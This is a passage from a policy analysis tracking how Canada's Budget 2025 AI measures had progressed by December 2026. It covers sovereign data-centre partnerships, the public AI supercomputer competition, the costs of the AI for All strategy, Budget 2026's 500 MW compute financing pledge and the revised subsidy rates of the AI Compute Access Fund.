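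TechStat was more popular. CUPE had been asking for such a program and wanted unions to help design it. Signal49 also praised it. The Dais hoped to work with Statistics Canada on the research, but warned that earlier cuts at the agency had ended two surveys that tracked AI adoption, one on businesses' use of digital technology and one on Canadians' internet use. TechStat would have to make up for some of that lost data while the agency faced new cuts.

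## What became of the measures by December 2026

By early December 2026 the government had started work on most of its AI promises from Budget 2025, but none of the promised computing infrastructure was running. It had also gone well beyond the budget, with a national strategy in June that listed about $2.4 billion for AI and an offer in the second Carney budget, in November, to help data centres find financing.

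### Passing the budget

The House of Commons approved Budget 2025 on 17 November 2025 by 170 votes to 168. Carney led a minority government, and a defeat would probably have forced an election. The next day the government introduced Bill C-15, the main bill to implement the budget. Most of the AI measures were spending plans, which normally get their money through appropriation bills, so they depended less on Bill C-15 than the budget's tax changes did.

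The budget had also promised to let the Canada Infrastructure Bank invest in AI infrastructure. In January 2026 the government listed the bank among the federal bodies that might receive data-centre proposals, so it evidently expected the bank to play some part, though this doesn't prove that the bank had the power to invest. In May the government confirmed that it had not yet committed any funding to the projects.

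### Private data centres

The call for private projects ran from 15 January to 15 February 2026. The Government of Canada's *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres* invited proposals from Canadian firms and consortiums planning data centres that could draw more than 100 megawatts (MW) of electricity. The government preferred projects with a clear path to completion, Indigenous participation, a small environmental impact and Canadian suppliers. "Sovereignty factors" were one of seven criteria, but the call did not define the term. ISED planned to use AI to help summarise the proposals.

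The successful applicants would get a non-binding memorandum of understanding, which provides no funding. Funding is the main obstacle for projects of this size. The law firm Torys (2026) cited an estimate by the investment company Brookfield that a very large data centre costs about $10 million per megawatt to build, plus more than $30 million per megawatt for the computing equipment. At those rates, the smallest eligible project would cost at least $4 billion, probably in US dollars, which is more than four times the budget's entire compute measure.

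The first project became public on 11 May, when the Government of Canada (2026) announced that it was "advancing work" with the telecommunications company TELUS on a large data centre in British Columbia. The government explained the memorandum process but did not mention that TELUS had signed one. According to TelecomTV's *Telus and Government of Canada advance work*, the company planned three sites with a combined 150 MW and more than 60,000 AI chips by 2032. TELUS also reported that its first AI data centre, in Rimouski, Quebec, had sold out. If so, the company needed government less as a customer than developers had suggested before the budget.

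By June the government was finalising several partnerships. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), better known as AI for All, put their proposed capacity at 850 MW by 2030, with room to grow to 2,300 MW. It estimated that commercial users in Canada would need 5,500 MW by 2030, so the partnerships would meet about 15 per cent of that demand even if every project opened on time. The government expected hyperscalers to supply much of the rest. TELUS's 150 MW would not be complete until 2032, so most of the 850 MW would have to come from projects that the strategy does not name.

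### The public supercomputer

The competition to build the public supercomputer opened on 15 April 2026, five months after the budget. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026) credited the funding to both Budget 2024 and Budget 2025. This supports the view that the 2025 measure was largely an expansion of the earlier project.

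The winner could receive up to about $890 million over seven fiscal years, starting in 2026-27, to design, build and operate the machine, according to the Government of Canada's *Program guide*. That maximum is 26 per cent more than the previously planned $705 million, which the OECD's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program (AI SCIP)* (2026) still listed in July.

The $890 million offer equals 96 per cent of the budget's $925.6 million, but the budget's figure covers spending to March 2030 and the program's runs to March 2033, so some of the offer may fall outside the budget's total. The budget's figure probably also includes the $95 million secure facility for government, which is not part of the competition. The $890 million is therefore more safely described as the most the government has offered a builder than as the share of the budget measure it has committed.

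The government wanted one recipient, either a single organisation or a consortium. Applications closed on 1 June, according to the Government of Canada's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program*. The government said in a webinar for applicants that it expected to notify the winner in the fall of 2026, but it does not appear to have announced one by 5 December. The $890 million remains an offer until the government signs an agreement. AI for All set 2031 as the target for finishing the machine.

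The competition settled two questions that the budget had left open. The system must be in Canada and under Canadian governance, and its users will be researchers and companies. The April announcement also described it as Canadian-owned. The system therefore differs from the cloud for health records and public finances that Signal49 expected the $925.6 million to buy, and from the public-sector system that CUPE wanted. AI for All promised separate investment in secure government systems, including a sovereign cloud, but did not give an amount.

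### What AI for All cost

In the budget, the government had promised the new AI strategy by the end of 2025. It published the strategy's six themes, or "pillars", in the Spring Economic Update (Torys, *Canada launches Artificial Intelligence Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program*, 2026). Carney launched the full strategy at a Toronto hospital on 4 June 2026.

Some reports put its cost at $2 billion. Riehl (2026), in *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*, gave the higher figure in his title. The strategy has no total and no cost table, but it does give amounts for ten investments that it does not credit to Budget 2025:

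| Measure in AI for All | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI Compute Access Fund | $700 million |
| AI adoption and commercialisation through the Regional Development Agencies | $500 million |
| Canadian Tech Growth Fund, which can buy shares in AI companies | $500 million |
| First "AI mission", to improve health care | $200 million |
| Commercialisation programs at the three AI institutes | $130 million |
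| Health Sector Data Space, to link health data sets | $100 million |
| Expansion of the VITAL hospital-data project to five more provinces | $100 million |
| CAISI | $50 million |
| Help for artists and other creators using AI | $50 million |
| CanCode, which teaches digital skills to children | $30 million |
| **Total** | **$2,360 million** |

The $2.3 billion figure appears to be the better of the two, though slightly low, since the total is $2.36 billion. That total excludes a $500 million program at the Business Development Bank of Canada, a federal lender, to help smaller firms finance AI tools. The strategy describes this as a program the government will "utilize", and much of the money should return as firms repay their loans. Including the program would bring the total to $2.86 billion.

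As far as the strategy's labels show, none of the $2.36 billion repeats Budget 2025 money. The strategy credits another $3.66 billion to that budget: $1.75 billion to encourage venture capital, $1.7 billion for recruiting researchers, $159 million for protecting intellectual property, and $50 million for a national job-search site with AI matching. Most of this is for purposes much broader than AI. The supercomputer appears without an amount, and the strategy refers separately to "more than $2 billion in existing investments" in compute. Adding up every figure in the document would therefore count a good deal of old money as new.

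The ten investments may not all be net new money. Without a cost table, readers cannot tell whether departments will have to fund some of them from their existing budgets, as Statistics Canada had to do with TechStat. The Tech Growth Fund differs from a grant because the government would own shares that could rise or fall in value.

The strategy was closer in content to Budget 2024 than to Budget 2025. It restored money for business adoption, which the 2025 budget's AI section had lacked, and set a target of raising the share of businesses using AI from 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034. It also met part of the Dais' request for public education, with free introductory courses and AI training for more than 3,000 teachers. For mid-career workers, the government promised only to "assess" existing training and expand employer-led programs. The strategy did not set aside new money to replace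 the 2024 retraining funds.

### CAISI and the promised laws

The strategy's $50 million for CAISI matched the institute's original budget. The government wants CAISI to track emerging risks, do technical research and conduct "transparent evaluations of AI models". The institute already funds outside researchers, and evaluations would move it closer to testing the most advanced models itself. The strategy does not specify how many years the money covers. CAISI's annual budget would grow sharply if it spent the money by March 2029, when its first grant ends, but over a longer period the money might do little more than keep the institute open.

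CAISI accounts for 2.1 per cent of the ten investments. Safety and regulation together made up 2.3 per cent of the 2024 package, so the balance of spending barely changed. Chartier-Edwards and co-authors had criticised Budget 2025 for neglecting safeguards, and the new money only partly addresses that criticism.

The government promised a new consumer privacy law and an online safety law covering deepfakes and interactions with chatbots. It also planned a certification program to help people identify trustworthy AI products. The strategy did not propose a general AI law to replace the lapsed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Riehl found few details on privacy or regulation in the strategy and reported that Carney promised more information within weeks.

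### AI in the public service

Budget 2025 had given the new Office of Digital Transformation no dedicated funding. In AI for All, the government put the office in charge of speeding up the purchase and delivery of AI across departments. It also announced a fellowship program to bring technical experts into government and promised to keep people involved in "meaningful decisions". That promise is important because CUPE fears automated decisions, but its effect will depend on which decisions count as meaningful.

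Funding came in Budget 2026, which gave $1 billion to a Government Transformation Fund and $21.8 million to a fellowship program, according to *Did the budget forget the internet… again?* (Osborne, 2026). Both belong to Digital Transformation Canada, a new federal body that appears to have taken over the office's role. Osborne, of the Canadian SHIELD Institute, called this the budget's biggest new digital spending but noted that the government had not described the projects it would pay for. The money could support Canadian suppliers or pay for more foreign software.

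AI for All's plans for the public service do not mention the "made-in-Canada AI tool" that Shared Services Canada was to develop, although the strategy does require government AI systems to work equally well in English and French. The strategy also gives no figure for money saved through AI or for positions that departments no longer need because of it.

In December 2026 it was too early to judge the savings, because the Comprehensive Expenditure Review's main cuts began in the 2026-27 fiscal year, which ends on 31 March 2027, and the plan to remove about 16,000 positions runs until 2028-29. Even complete accounts would show only how much less a department spent. To credit AI with the difference, the government would also have to show that staff were handling the same work in fewer hours, and that the savings did not come from closing programs or leaving posts vacant.

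### TechStat

AI for All confirmed that the government would use TechStat to guide policy but did not include any results from the program. The strategy's main figures on business use come from Statistics Canada but cover an earlier period: 12 per cent of businesses used AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and 14.5 per cent planned to do so by mid-2026.

TechStat can use these figures as a starting point. They also show why the program is needed, since the government's measurements are far more limited than its forecasts. In its strategy, the government predicts up to 250,000 new jobs from AI adoption by 2031. Counting jobs that mention AI would not be enough to test this, because some would replace older jobs and others would have existed anyway. TechStat would have to track employment over several years in firms that adopt AI and in similar firms that do not.

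### Budget 2026 and the 500 megawatts

The government tabled its next budget, "Masters of our destiny", on 5 November 2026 (Department of Finance Canada, *Budget 2026*, 2026). In it, the government returned to the problem of how to finance data centres that would serve Canadian companies, which the memoranda had left unsolved.

It promised to help Canadian AI companies access 500 MW of sovereign compute through "new financial tools, such as backstops and offtake agreements". In an offtake agreement, a buyer commits in advance to buy a set amount of capacity. A backstop is a promise to cover some of the loss if a buyer cannot pay. The government had been considering similar tools since Budget 2025.

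BetaKit's *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026) explains why start-ups might need this help. Developers must show lenders that they have reliable customers before they can borrow enough to build. Large foreign companies with strong credit can sign long contracts, while a young Canadian company may not know whether it will exist in five years, so developers sell to the large companies first. Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister who helped design the 2024 compute strategy, called the start-ups' position a "Catch-22". The government seemed likely to combine the orders of many small companies and guarantee payment for the capacity.

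This could cost the government very little if the start-ups grow and pay their bills. If many of them fail, the government would have to cover the shortfall or find other buyers, possibly at a lower price. By the Brookfield estimate, building and equipping 500 MW of data centres would cost at least $20 billion. Only part of that would be at risk under a guarantee, but even a small part could exceed all the funding in Budget 2025's AI section. BetaKit reported that the plan still appeared to be under development, so there is no good basis yet for estimating the cost.

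The 500 MW target exceeds Canada's current AI data-centre capacity, which Boston Consulting Group estimated at about 300 MW, according to BetaKit. But Mullin thought 500 MW might be only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029, and Bell alone was planning a 1,200 MW centre in Saskatchewan. The target may overlap with the 850 MW that the government's data-centre partners had proposed, so adding the two could count some capacity twice.

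Budget 2026 also included money for digital regulation and AI governance, according to NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre* (2026).

### The larger AI Compute Access Fund

On 26 November 2026 Solomon opened the next phase of the AI Compute Access Fund, which had grown from $300 million to $1 billion. The government had already promised the extra $700 million in AI for All in June, although headlines such as Stan's *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds* (2026) made it look like new spending.

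The more important change was in the subsidy rates. BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (2026) reports that the fund will pay up to 80 per cent of a firm's eligible costs if the firm buys from a sovereign, Canadian-owned provider, and up to 50 per cent otherwise. The higher rate was previously 67 per cent.

Suppose a start-up needs computing that costs $1 million from any provider. If it chooses a Canadian-owned one, the fund pays $800,000 and the start-up pays $200,000. With another eligible provider, the fund and the start-up each pay $500,000. The Canadian provider could charge $2.5 million for the same service and the start-up would still pay only $500,000, because the fund would cover the other $2 million. Under the old rate, the Canadian provider could charge only about 1.5 times its competitor's price before the start-up would pay more by choosing it.

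The new rates therefore give Canadian providers a strong advantage, but they also weaken the pressure on them to keep prices down, so the government's money could go to higher prices instead of more computing. Solomon argued that the change would increase demand for Canadian providers and so support investment in infrastructure owned and run in Canada. The ownership test also partly addresses the Council of Canadian Innovators' concern that sovereign compute money would go to hyperscalers, because an American-owned data centre in Ontario would not qualify for the higher rate.

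Solomon also announced more than $52 million for 45 companies. With the $66 million for 44 companies in May, the fund had committed just over $118 million to 89 companies, an average of about $1.3 million each. More than 1,300 had applied by July 2025, so fewer than 7 per cent had received an award.

Health and life sciences companies can apply to the new call until 4 January 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Canadian govt boosts investment in AI Compute Access Fund*. Applicants must have fewer than 500 employees, and either revenue or a first major round of venture capital. They also need an existing agreement with a compute provider, which may be difficult for start-ups that cannot find capacity. Faisal (2026) reports in *Canada Pours Another $700 Million Into AI Compute* that the program runs until 31 March 2030. That leaves about 40 months to use the remaining $882 million, more than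 seven times what the fund committed in its first year and a half.
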